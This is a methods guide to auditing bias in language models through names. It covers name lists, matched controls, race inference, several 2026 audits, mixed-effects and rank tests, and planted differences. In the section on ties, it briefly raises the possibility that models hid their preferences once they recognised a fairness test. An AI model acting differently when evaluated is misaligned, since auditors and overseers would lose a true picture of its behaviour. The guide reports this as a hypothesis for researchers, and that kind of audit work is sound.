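However, names often matched the majority verdict partly because the three lists of names supplied three of the seven or eight verdicts in most comparisons, and so helped to determine the majority. The majority can also be a poor guide to how a model treats real users. A model may respond to names as it does to most other cues and still give different advice to people who write in AAVE.

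### Which race the models infer

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts, choosing between Black, White and unknown. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names from Rosenman and co-authors | 11.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
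| Names from Tzioumis | 4.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Earlier conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

People are much better at inferring race from a first name. In Gaddis's survey, respondents identified Black first names without a surname as Black 75% of the time, although they saw only the name, without a question about weight loss or overtime.

The choice of name list made a large difference to GPT-5.2's results. The names from Rosenman and co-authors include highly distinctive ones such as Jamarcus and Laquanda. The selection from Elder and Hayes includes Jackson, Byron and Wanda, which many readers would not take for Black names, and Leticia and Mayra, which they might take for Hispanic ones.

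A model's guess about the user often predicted its answer better than the intended cue did. Llama was 5.0 percentage points more likely to recommend a doctor when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was White. The intended race changed this probability by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher for users it guessed were Black, and $238 higher for users with a Black cue.

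If GPT-5.2's salary advice depended only on the race it inferred, and it assumed everyone else was White, the names from Rosenman and co-authors would produce a gap of $441 (0.356 × $1,239), and those from Elder and Hayes a gap of $107. A tester could find a weak effect because the model rarely recognised the cue, even if it treated the two races quite differently.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In GPT-5.2, inferred race predicted the answers only in the salary task, and that effect was not significant in a version of the analysis with more controls for wording. The regressions also had no term for the type of cue. In OLMo, nearly all the correct guesses of "Black" came from explicit labels, so an effect of the labels could look like an effect of inferred race.

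Cues can also change answers without any inference about race. OLMo never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of any model. It may have responded to the grammar or to how simple the text was. AAVE lowered the reading level of the prompts by 0.7 school grades, and earlier conversations raised it by about five grades.

### When no name means a White user

Llama and OLMo guessed "White" for nearly all prompts without a cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", so comparing each name with a prompt that has no name may not avoid these problems.

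Suppose two models both score users with White names at 7.0 and users with Black names at 6.6. The first treats an unnamed user as White and also scores that user at 7.0. Compared with this baseline, Black names appear to carry a penalty of 0.4 and White names no advantage. The second does not treat the unnamed user as any particular race and scores that user at 6.8, so Black names appear to carry a penalty of 0.2 and White names a bonus of 0.2. The apparent penalties and bonuses differ only because the models score the unnamed user differently.

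Even a model that guesses "White" may not treat an unnamed user like one with a White cue. The regressions by Tonneau and colleagues give these differences in suggested salary, after accounting for the inferred race and the reading level:

| Model | Black cue, compared with a White cue | No cue, compared with a White cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +$164 | −$697 |
| OLMo 2 | +$150 | −$578 |
| GPT-5.2 | +$238 | +$289 |

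In Llama and OLMo, leaving out the cue changed the suggested salary about four times as much as changing the race it signalled. These figures combine all types of cue, so they do not isolate the effect of names. Still, a tester who wants to measure the effect of race should compare Black names directly with White ones, using the same memory line for both.

### Names and labels in a pain audit

In November 2026, Young and Matthews compared names with explicit labels in an audit of medical advice, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They tested 24 configurations of 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and a few others. The models rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The patient was a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and Young and Matthews compared each group with White men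 on the same case.

Young and Matthews drafted six of the cases with the help of Claude and used two full names per group in them. The White and Black names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, followed Bertrand and Mullainathan. They chose the Hispanic and Asian names themselves, without checking what race people associated with them. Another 50 cases came from Q-Pain, an existing set written by a clinician. For these, they used ten first names per group from Tzioumis's data, and the pronouns still revealed the patient's sex.

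None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points. The opioid results were less precise, and gaps of about 20 percentage points remained possible for four of the models on the six drafted cases.

Names and labels gave similar results. On the Q-Pain cases, Black patients received slightly higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations with labels (median difference 0.03 points) and 12 of 17 with names (0.02 points). Six differences were significant after a correction within a single configuration, all of them from explicit labels and in favour of Black patients.

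Young and Matthews did not check whether the models inferred race from the names. In the multi-cue study, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for only 12% of the prompts that used Black names from Tzioumis. If the models in the pain audit were no better at this, the version with names was hardly a test of race.

The cases also left the models little room to vary their ratings. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed that rating, but the clinical details still explained at least 79% of the variation in each configuration's ratings on Q-Pain.

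Google's Gemma 3 12B would have seemed to underrate White men's pain if Greg Baker had been the only control name. It gave him an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names in the drafted cases. The other White man, Todd Walsh, got 7.77, which was typical of the rest. On average, the other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. Each name's average came from 30 answers, however, so the gap between the two men amounts to three answers that differ by one point. Young and Matthews did not test the gap for significance and treat it as a hypothesis.

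### User names in ChatGPT

Chatbots can also have access to their users' names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study at OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because it had stored the name from an earlier conversation. They replayed the first message of real chats with different stored names and compared the answers.

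In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece". When the user's name was Anthony, 95% of responses interpreted "ece" as electrical and computer engineering and 5% as early childhood education. When the name was Ashley, the two interpretations were about equally common.

Because answers vary by chance, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a harmful stereotype from the rate of pairs that fitted it. If education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony counts as a harmful pair, the score is roughly

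**0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45**

A model that gave both users the same mix of answers would score 0.

One study used separate lists of names for gender and race. For gender, it used the 15 most common names for each sex among Americans born from 1960 to 2023, such as Jennifer and Michael. Each name was given to more than 500,000 babies, at least 98% of them of one sex. For race, it used 40 names for each combination of race and sex, taken from an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues.

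The names on the race lists are less alike. The Black women's names include Queen and Precious, which are ordinary English words. The Asian women's names include An, In and My, which a model might not recognize as Asian names, or as names at all. Eloundou and colleagues do not report matching the lists on frequency or class.

In 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini, answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes affected well under 1% of answers on average. They were most common when users asked for a story, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six models tested, had the highest rate.

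Another model, GPT-4o, judged which pairs of answers were stereotypical. Its ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White users, so the results for race are less reliable than those for gender.

Swapping a stored name also leaves the user's message unchanged. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and about different topics, and that their method cannot detect bias resulting from these differences. The large effects of AAVE in the multi-cue study suggest that this gap is serious.

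### Why hiring tests disagree

Young and Matthews summarise three tests from 2024, all on models that are now old. Salinas and colleagues found that models gave worse advice about people whose names are associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst advice about those with Black women's names. Nghiem and colleagues found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. An and colleagues found that hiring emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, but the result depended on the prompt.

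The first two results are opposite for White women. The choice of names, the task or the prompt could explain the difference. Testers cannot tell which from published results alone, so they have to run the same names through several models and tasks.

The multi-cue study did this, and the same cues gave different results in different models. In legal advice, the ratio of Black to White outcomes was between 0.95 and 1.00 in Llama for every cue, but between 0.98 and 1.06 in OLMo. The answer format can also matter. According to Young and Matthews, a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and triage found that switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the names.

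A large difference between two models' answers doesn't necessarily mean that their biases differ. In the pain audit, one copy of Gemma recommended high opioid doses about 25 percentage points more often than another copy on a different service. But each copy recommended them at about the same rate for every patient group, so the difference between the copies disappears when the tester subtracts one group's rate from another's within each copy.

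When a test uses 50 names per group, the choice of list seems less likely to explain disagreements than the model, the task or the prompt. The case of Greg Baker suggests that the names could easily explain disagreements when a test uses only one or two per group.

### Choosing a White control for a Black name

Suppose a tester wants a White woman's name as the control for a Black woman's name, matched on perceived class, frequency and token count. The class ratings could come from databases such as those of Elder and Hayes or Crabtree and co-authors. The token counts have to come from the tokeniser of the model under test.

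The figures in this example are invented:

| Name | Bearers | Letters | Tokens | Bearers of the intended race | Women | Class (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | 9,000 | 6 | 2 | 88% | 99% | 3.8 |
| White name A | 60,000 | 5 | 1 | 95% | 99% | 5.1 |
| White name B | 8,000 | 7 | 2 | 86% | 98% | 3.9 |
| White name C | 9,500 | 6 | 2 | 89% | 99% | 4.9 |
| White name D | 1,500 | 8 | 3 | 90% | 99% | 3.7 |

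Names A and D drop out because they have the wrong number of tokens. To choose between B and C, the tester can adapt the formula that Nayeem and Rafiei used to match their pairs:

**mismatch = |Δ ln bearers| + 0.25 × |Δ letters| + 1.5 × |Δ race share| + 1.5 × |Δ share of women| + |Δ class|**

Here Δ is the difference between the two names, and a lower total means a closer match. The class term is new, because the original formula did not include class. (It also added a small penalty if the names began with different letters, which this example leaves out.)

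For name B, the total is 0.12 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.10 = 0.51. For name C, it is 0.05 + 0 + 0.015 + 0 + 1.10 = 1.17. Name B has the lower total, so it is the better control. If the tester had ignored class, C would have been better, with a total of 0.07 against 0.41 for B. The weights are a matter of judgement, but B remains the better control as long as the weight on class is above about 0.34.

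The tester would then build perhaps 20 such pairs for women and 20 for men, and check that the Black and White names also match on average. Next, the tester would ask the model which race it infers from each name in the actual prompt. If the model rarely identifies the Black names as Black, finding no difference is weak evidence about race. More distinctive names would help, but would probably make the class match worse.

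Names in a well-matched set still differ in several ways. One name may be more frequent in training text or belong to a famous person. Two names that are each two tokens long can also split into very different pieces, and one piece may be a word with its own associations.

Names can also differ in the age, religion and ancestry they suggest. In the multi-cue study, the Black women's names include Hattie and Minnie, which suggest an older generation, and the White women's names include Kinsleigh, which suggests a young one. The White men's names include Yitzchok and Stavros, which suggest a Jewish and a Greek background. The tester can add birth years to the formula and remove names with a strong religious or national association, but each new condition leaves fewer names to choose from.

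White name B may also be atypical of White names because it was matched on class. A tester who wants to know what typical users experience should instead draw names in proportion to how common they are in each group.

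## Assembling, checking and analysing a set of controls

A tester doesn't have to settle on one kind of control. Each kind leaves a different part of the name's effect in the estimate, so a good test uses several and keeps the results apart. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the question, including the entity it concerns and the score that will count.
2. Choose at least two kinds of control.
3. Draw several entities of each kind.
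4. Probe what the tested model knows about each name and what it associates with it.
5. Balance the order of the names and the wording of the prompts.
6. Fix the analysis before collecting the answers.
7. Report the difference from each kind of control separately.

The second kind of control is most useful if it could contradict the tester's preferred explanation. Someone who suspects that a model favours Microsoft would mainly use rivals, and could add a version with no name in case the model is biased against them. Someone who suspects that the model penalises unfamiliar names would start with invented names and add obscure real ones, in case the invented names simply sound bad.

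Averaging the results from different kinds of control makes little sense. The four controls in the storage example gave estimates of +0.6, +1.2, +0.5 and +0.1, which average +0.6. If the tester added a second invented name that also scored +1.2, the average would rise to +0.72, even though the model had not changed.

### Why one control name is not enough

Suppose a tester runs the storage prompt a thousand times with Microsoft and a thousand times with one invented supplier. This gives a precise figure for the gap between these two names, but it is poor evidence about how the model treats unknown suppliers in general, because another invented name might have scored half a point higher.

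Psychologists who study language have known about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. According to *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013), Clark argued that words have quirks, just as the people in an experiment do, and that researchers have to allow for the quirks of both.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) give an example in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. If part of the brain responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", the usual analysis supports a conclusion only about those six words, although researchers would like to conclude that this part responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs.

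Westfall and colleagues also simulated brain-imaging experiments in which the stimuli varied moderately. Allowing for that variation shrank the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 people and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. Adding people made the problem worse because it increased the researchers' confidence in results from the same few stimuli. Taking more samples from a language model similarly increases confidence in results from a single control name.

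In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson found that the mistake can, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended one, so a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one at least half the time. To avoid this, Judd, Westfall and Kenny propose in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers use several stimuli and treat them as a sample from a larger population, as they already do with people.

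### How many names and how many samples

The uncertainty in a control mean has two sources. Names of the same kind differ from one another, and a model's answers vary even when the name stays the same. With *k* names and *m* samples for each name, the standard error is

**√(between² / k + within² / (k × m))**

where *between* is the standard deviation of the names' true means and *within* is the standard deviation of repeated answers. If the first is 0.3 points and the second is 1.0, a budget of 1,000 samples gives these results:

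| Control names | Samples per name | Standard error of the control mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 |

With one name, even a million samples would leave the standard error at 0.30. A tester who treated the 1,000 answers as independent evidence about unknown suppliers would get 0.03, ten times too small.

The number of names a test needs depends on how much the results vary between names, which a small pilot can estimate. Suppose a pilot uses 20 invented names with 50 samples each, and the 20 means have a standard deviation of 0.33. If samples for a single name have a standard deviation of 1.0, sampling alone contributes a variance of 1.0² / 50 = 0.02 to the means, so the names themselves have a standard deviation of about √(0.33² − 0.02) = 0.30.

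A test with many model calls can still have too few names. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini asked language models 248,400 times whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The 36 founder names included only three for each combination of gender and origin. Facchini warns that small differences between origins can change sign when one name is removed. Kong had the same problem with 55,440 name swaps built from 60 names, and calculated uncertainty by resampling pairs of names instead of treating every swap as independent.

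Prompts are also a sample, which matters in two ways that Barr and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary test of cat food. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, and some prefer one recipe to another. Likewise, some prompts produce higher scores for every supplier, and some produce higher scores for Microsoft in particular.

Running every name in every prompt cancels prompt effects that are the same for all names, but not variation in Microsoft's advantage from prompt to prompt. If that advantage has a standard deviation of 0.4 between prompts, using four prompts adds a standard error of 0.4 / √4 = 0.2, however many control names there are. A tester who wants to generalise beyond those four prompts would then gain more from writing more prompts than from adding names.

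A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of sample at once:

**score = average + target effect + control name + prompt + (prompt × target) + error**

The control name and the two prompt terms are random effects, so the statistical model estimates how much names and prompts vary in general, instead of treating the ones in the test as the only ones of interest. The last term is a random slope. Barr and colleagues show that leaving out such a term can drastically raise the false-positive rate if the effect varies.

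A simpler alternative is to average the samples for each name in each prompt, subtract the control scores from the target's scores in the same prompt, and analyse the differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired comparisons of this kind because they remove differences in question difficulty. It also warns that large numbers of related answers make statistical significance easy to reach.

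### Whether the target is unusual

A target can differ from the average control without being unusual. Suppose Microsoft scores 0.4 points above the mean of 20 control names, with 1,000 samples for Microsoft and 50 for each control. On the figures above, the standard error of this gap is about 0.08, so the model almost certainly rates Microsoft above the average control. But the control names' means also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these means follow a normal distribution, about one ordinary name in ten would score at least 0.4 points above the average of 20 others.

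A rank test checks directly whether a single target stands out, without assuming a normal distribution. The tester scores the target and the controls in the same way, counts the controls that score at least as high as the target, and calculates

**p = (1 + controls at or above the target) / (1 + number of controls)**

With 19 controls and the target, there are 20 names. If the target is no different from the rest, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. If two controls score higher, p is 3/20, or 0.15. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 39 controls, and a one-sided test at the 1% level needs at least 99. More samples per name make the ranking more reliable but don't lower these minimums.

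The calculation assumes that the names are exchangeable, meaning that before the test there was no reason to expect the target to rank higher or lower than any control. Microsoft is not exchangeable with 19 invented suppliers. If it ranks first, the result shows only that the model treats Microsoft differently from unknown firms, which was already expected. The target and each control also need the same number of samples, because means from fewer samples are noisier and more likely to be extreme.

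The list of 1,200 companies that Elbouanani and colleagues used shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. It contains 20 North American technology companies, so Google has 19 controls from its own region and sector. Google had the highest score on the whole list, so it ranks first among the 20, which gives p = 1/20. But fame could explain that rank. The p-value is also valid only if the tester chose Google as the target before seeing the scores, since one of the 20 has to come first.

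### Probing the names

The knowledge probe sorts the controls into names the model recognises and names it doesn't, which also completes the screening of invented names. A connotation probe tests what a name suggests when the model has no facts about the firm. The tester presents each name on its own in a new conversation and asks the model to guess the firm's country, sector, size and age, and to say how good its products sound. The tester repeats the questions several times to see which impressions are stable.

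Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) probed the names in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests of language models in hiring, lending and medical triage, in this way. Four models and a panel of ten people all identified the intended race of every name. But the names' perceived social class followed their race closely. Two of the models also rated the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad 70% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for the Hispanic names as effects of race.

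A model that recognises every name correctly in a probe may not draw the same inference during the main test. In the multi-cue study, for example, GPT-5.2 usually failed to identify users with Black names as Black. It is therefore best to ask the model about the name on its own and then again within the actual prompt.

Before seeing any scores from the main test, the tester should decide which probe results will disqualify a name. Otherwise it is tempting to find a reason to drop the one invented name with an odd score. Dropping it would hide some of the real variation between names and make the standard error too small.

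### Balancing order, wording and time

When a prompt lists several entities, each should appear in each position equally often. With four suppliers, four versions are enough:

| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft | Control A | Control B | Control C |
| 2 | Control A | Microsoft | Control C | Control B |
| 3 | Control B | Control C | Microsoft | Control A |
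| 4 | Control C | Control B | Control A | Microsoft |

This arrangement is called a Latin square. By the same principle, each name has to appear in every wording of the prompt and with every set of facts about the product or applicant.

The order in which the tester collects answers also matters, because companies change their models. Facchini found that from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who had collected the target's answers in September and the controls' in late October would have compared answers from two different models. Alternating between target and control throughout the run prevents this.

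Repeated samples are necessary even at temperature zero, which should make a model choose its most likely answer every time. Morla and colleagues sent the same request to a model three times at that setting and got two different decisions.

### Placebo swaps and planted differences

A placebo swap replaces one control with another of the same kind, such as one invented supplier with another. Nobody expects a difference, so the result shows how large a gap the test can produce without favouritism. With the spreads assumed above and 50 samples for each name, two invented suppliers would differ by about 0.37 points on average, so a gap of 0.4 between Microsoft and one invented supplier would not be unusual even without favouritism.

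A planted difference shows whether the test would detect a real bias. The tester adds a known amount to the scores of some names, runs the full analysis, and checks whether the analysis recovers that amount. If the analysis can't detect a planted difference of 0.2 points, finding no bias is weak evidence against a real bias of that size.

Changing the scores tests only the analysis. To also test the model's response, the tester can plant a difference in the prompt, for example by giving one supplier a slightly better delivery record. If the better record doesn't raise that supplier's score, the model probably isn't using the details enough for the test to be informative, or the scoring scale is too coarse to show a small preference.

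### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) combined most of these checks in a study of whether a result from a test on charitable aid also held elsewhere. In that test, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications without names from each of the three areas of *AgentFairBench*. They combined every application with 40 name pairs from Elder and Hayes's database, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked bundles of four. They made 40,726 requests in total, including the later additions.

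The bundles came in four types, with 150 of each type in each area:

| Type of bundle | Applications | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Open comparison | Identical | One from each racial group |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All from the same race and gender |
| Disguised comparison | Different in quality | One from each racial group |
| Placebo | Different in quality | All from the same race and gender, sorted into made-up groups |

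In the disguised bundles, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. A single bundle therefore didn't look like a test of race, but the tester could still estimate the effect of race across all the bundles.

Before collecting the data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose as their main question whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring would reverse when the models ranked applications instead of rating them. It did not reverse, and the estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three areas and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

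The hiring ratings came closest to showing an effect. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names, and the interval (0.002 to 0.092) just excluded zero before the correction. The estimate is about half the 0.090 found in the study of charitable aid, so a small advantage for Black names remains quite possible.

### How strong the null result is

Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings to see what the analysis could detect:

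| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates are close to the planted values, but only the two larger differences were distinguishable from zero. This check alone would not rule out effects as small as those in the aid study, where the largest ranking penalty was 0.067 positions.

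For hiring, an equivalence test gives stronger evidence because it checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran used the 0.067 positions as the limit and added 600 disguised bundles to the original 150. The larger sample rules out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

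The study did not check whether the models inferred race from the names in these prompts, so a weak cue could explain some of the null result, as in the pain audit. The choice of names mattered very little, though: leaving out any one name pair moved the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

### A wording effect that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the hiring instructions to see whether the results changed. Under one of the new wordings, Black names appeared to do worse than White names (estimated gap of −0.32).

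The cause was how they had distributed the names. For this part of the study, a fixed schedule assigned only some of the 40 name pairs to each application, and it happened to give Black names weaker applications. With the original wording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names averaged 3.39.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to −0.01. They then collected new answers with every group spread evenly across the applications, and the effect was +0.01, so the model had been responding to the quality of the applications rather than to the rewording.

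The same thing could easily happen in a test of companies. If a tester has 12 product descriptions and 40 supplier names and doesn't run every combination, the invented suppliers may be paired with descriptions of worse products. The simplest check is to average each description's score across all names, then compare these averages between the descriptions given to the target and those given to each kind of control.

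### Position, ties and tests that models recognise

Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions in the disguised rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest difference between demographic groups (0.049), although the gap between the two could be due to chance. If positions had not been balanced, the order effect could have been mistaken for a bias for or against a group.

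When researchers asked the models what a request was for, the models nearly always identified the open comparisons as tests of fairness. They also ranked all four candidates equally in every one of these bundles, possibly because a model hides its preferences when it detects a test.

However, the models also tied every bundle in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks may be a sensible answer for otherwise identical applications. The models described most of these bundles as fairness tests too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from that of identical content.

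Either way, an obvious comparison can miss a preference that would matter in use. The skincare experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* had the opposite problem, because even a tiny preference could decide every trial. A tester can avoid both problems by asking for separate ratings, or by varying the quality of the options in a balanced way, as in the disguised bundles.

### Why the largest gap grows by chance

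The gap between the highest and the lowest score tends to grow with the number of names, even if the model treats them all alike, so reporting it can be misleading when there are many controls.

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They gave each application six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. They divided this gap by the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt and took the result, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial bias.

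But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected gaps are:

| Number of scores | Expected largest gap, in standard deviations of the noise | Compared with two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 times |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 times |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 times |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 times |

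With six groups and no bias, the expected ratio is 2.25, so chance explains nearly all of the 2.4. Similarly, if a tester compares ten suppliers that a model treats identically, and each mean has a standard error of 0.1, the highest and lowest means will differ by about 0.31 points.

The correction is to compare the gap among six groups with the gap that six repeated runs would produce. In the final version of the study, this reduced the number of results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10. Most of the 10 came from cases where the model hardly varied between runs, which makes the ratio of the two gaps unreliable.

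Morla and colleagues also used a randomisation test. They shuffled the group labels among the six scores for each application, calculated each group's average across all applications, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest average. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how large a gap to expect if the labels don't matter. The labels have to be shuffled within each application, so that a strong application doesn't count as evidence for one group.

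This test found differences between groups in four of the 34 combinations of model, area and prompt style, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small rating advantage for Black names, which is in the same direction, but both studies draw on the same collection of applications. Each group had only five names, and Morla and colleagues say they can't separate the group's effect from that of the particular names.

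### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A tester who runs 36 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about two false positives even if the model has no bias. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%. Specifying one main comparison before the test, and correcting the others for multiple comparisons, keeps the tester from picking out a chance result as the main finding.

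The plan should state which names, prompts and scores count, how many samples each name gets, and how the analysis treats refusals. The choice of which results to count together can also affect how many are significant. Morla and colleagues changed their rule after seeing that the original would count some data twice. Four results were significant under the new rule, compared with six under the old one and three under a stricter correction. They report all three numbers, which lets readers judge the change.

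The choice of score matters for a similar reason. Facchini found that models favoured founders from elite universities. The gap in funding rates grew from 0.07 to 0.33 in DeepSeek's newer model. A tester who looked only at the amounts offered to funded founders would have missed this.

If the tester hopes to show that there is no meaningful bias, the plan also needs to state how large an effect counts as meaningful, and should include enough prompts to detect an effect of that size. Morla and colleagues calculate that, for a design like that of *AgentFairBench*, 12 applications with two runs each would detect a difference of half a standard deviation of the noise only 33% of the time, while 36 applications with three runs each would detect it 97% of the time.

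The report should give the date of the test and the exact version of the model. Facchini repeated the test on GPT-4.1 a year later, under the same version name, and the preference for elite universities was about four-fifths of its original size. The provider may have changed how it ran the model, but Facchini couldn't establish the cause.

### Choosing controls for each aim

The table gives a starting point for each aim. In every case, the tester should also balance order and wording, run placebo swaps, and use about 20 names of each kind where that many exist.

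| Aim | Controls | Checks | Claim the result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a name changes the answer at all | The same prompt with no name, and with a neutral placeholder | Ask the model to identify the entity from the masked prompt | Including this name raises or lowers the score by a certain amount |
| Look for an unfamiliarity penalty | Invented names, obscure real entities, and no name | Knowledge and connotation probes, and a check for refusals | The model scores names it doesn't know below an unnamed entity; it may be inferring size or risk |
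| Measure the reward for fame | Real entities with several levels of fame, and invented names | Knowledge probe, with size, sector and country matched | Better-known entities score higher among those the model recognises |
| Check for favouritism towards one entity | Several matched real rivals, and no name | Recent news, equal familiarity, and a rank test if there are enough rivals | The model rates the target above comparable entities; merit may still explain it |
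| Check whether a model favours its maker | Matched rivals, judged by models from at least three makers in a crossed design | Each model's knowledge of each company, and whether it knows who made it | The model is more favourable to its maker than other makers' models are |
| Compare groups of people | Many names per group, matched on class, age and frequency | The group the model infers from the actual prompt, and the effect of leaving out each name | Names that signal one group get different answers from names that signal another |
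| Show that a bias is small | Whichever controls suit the question above | Planted differences, and an equivalence limit set in advance | Any difference from these controls is smaller than the limit, for this model and these prompts |
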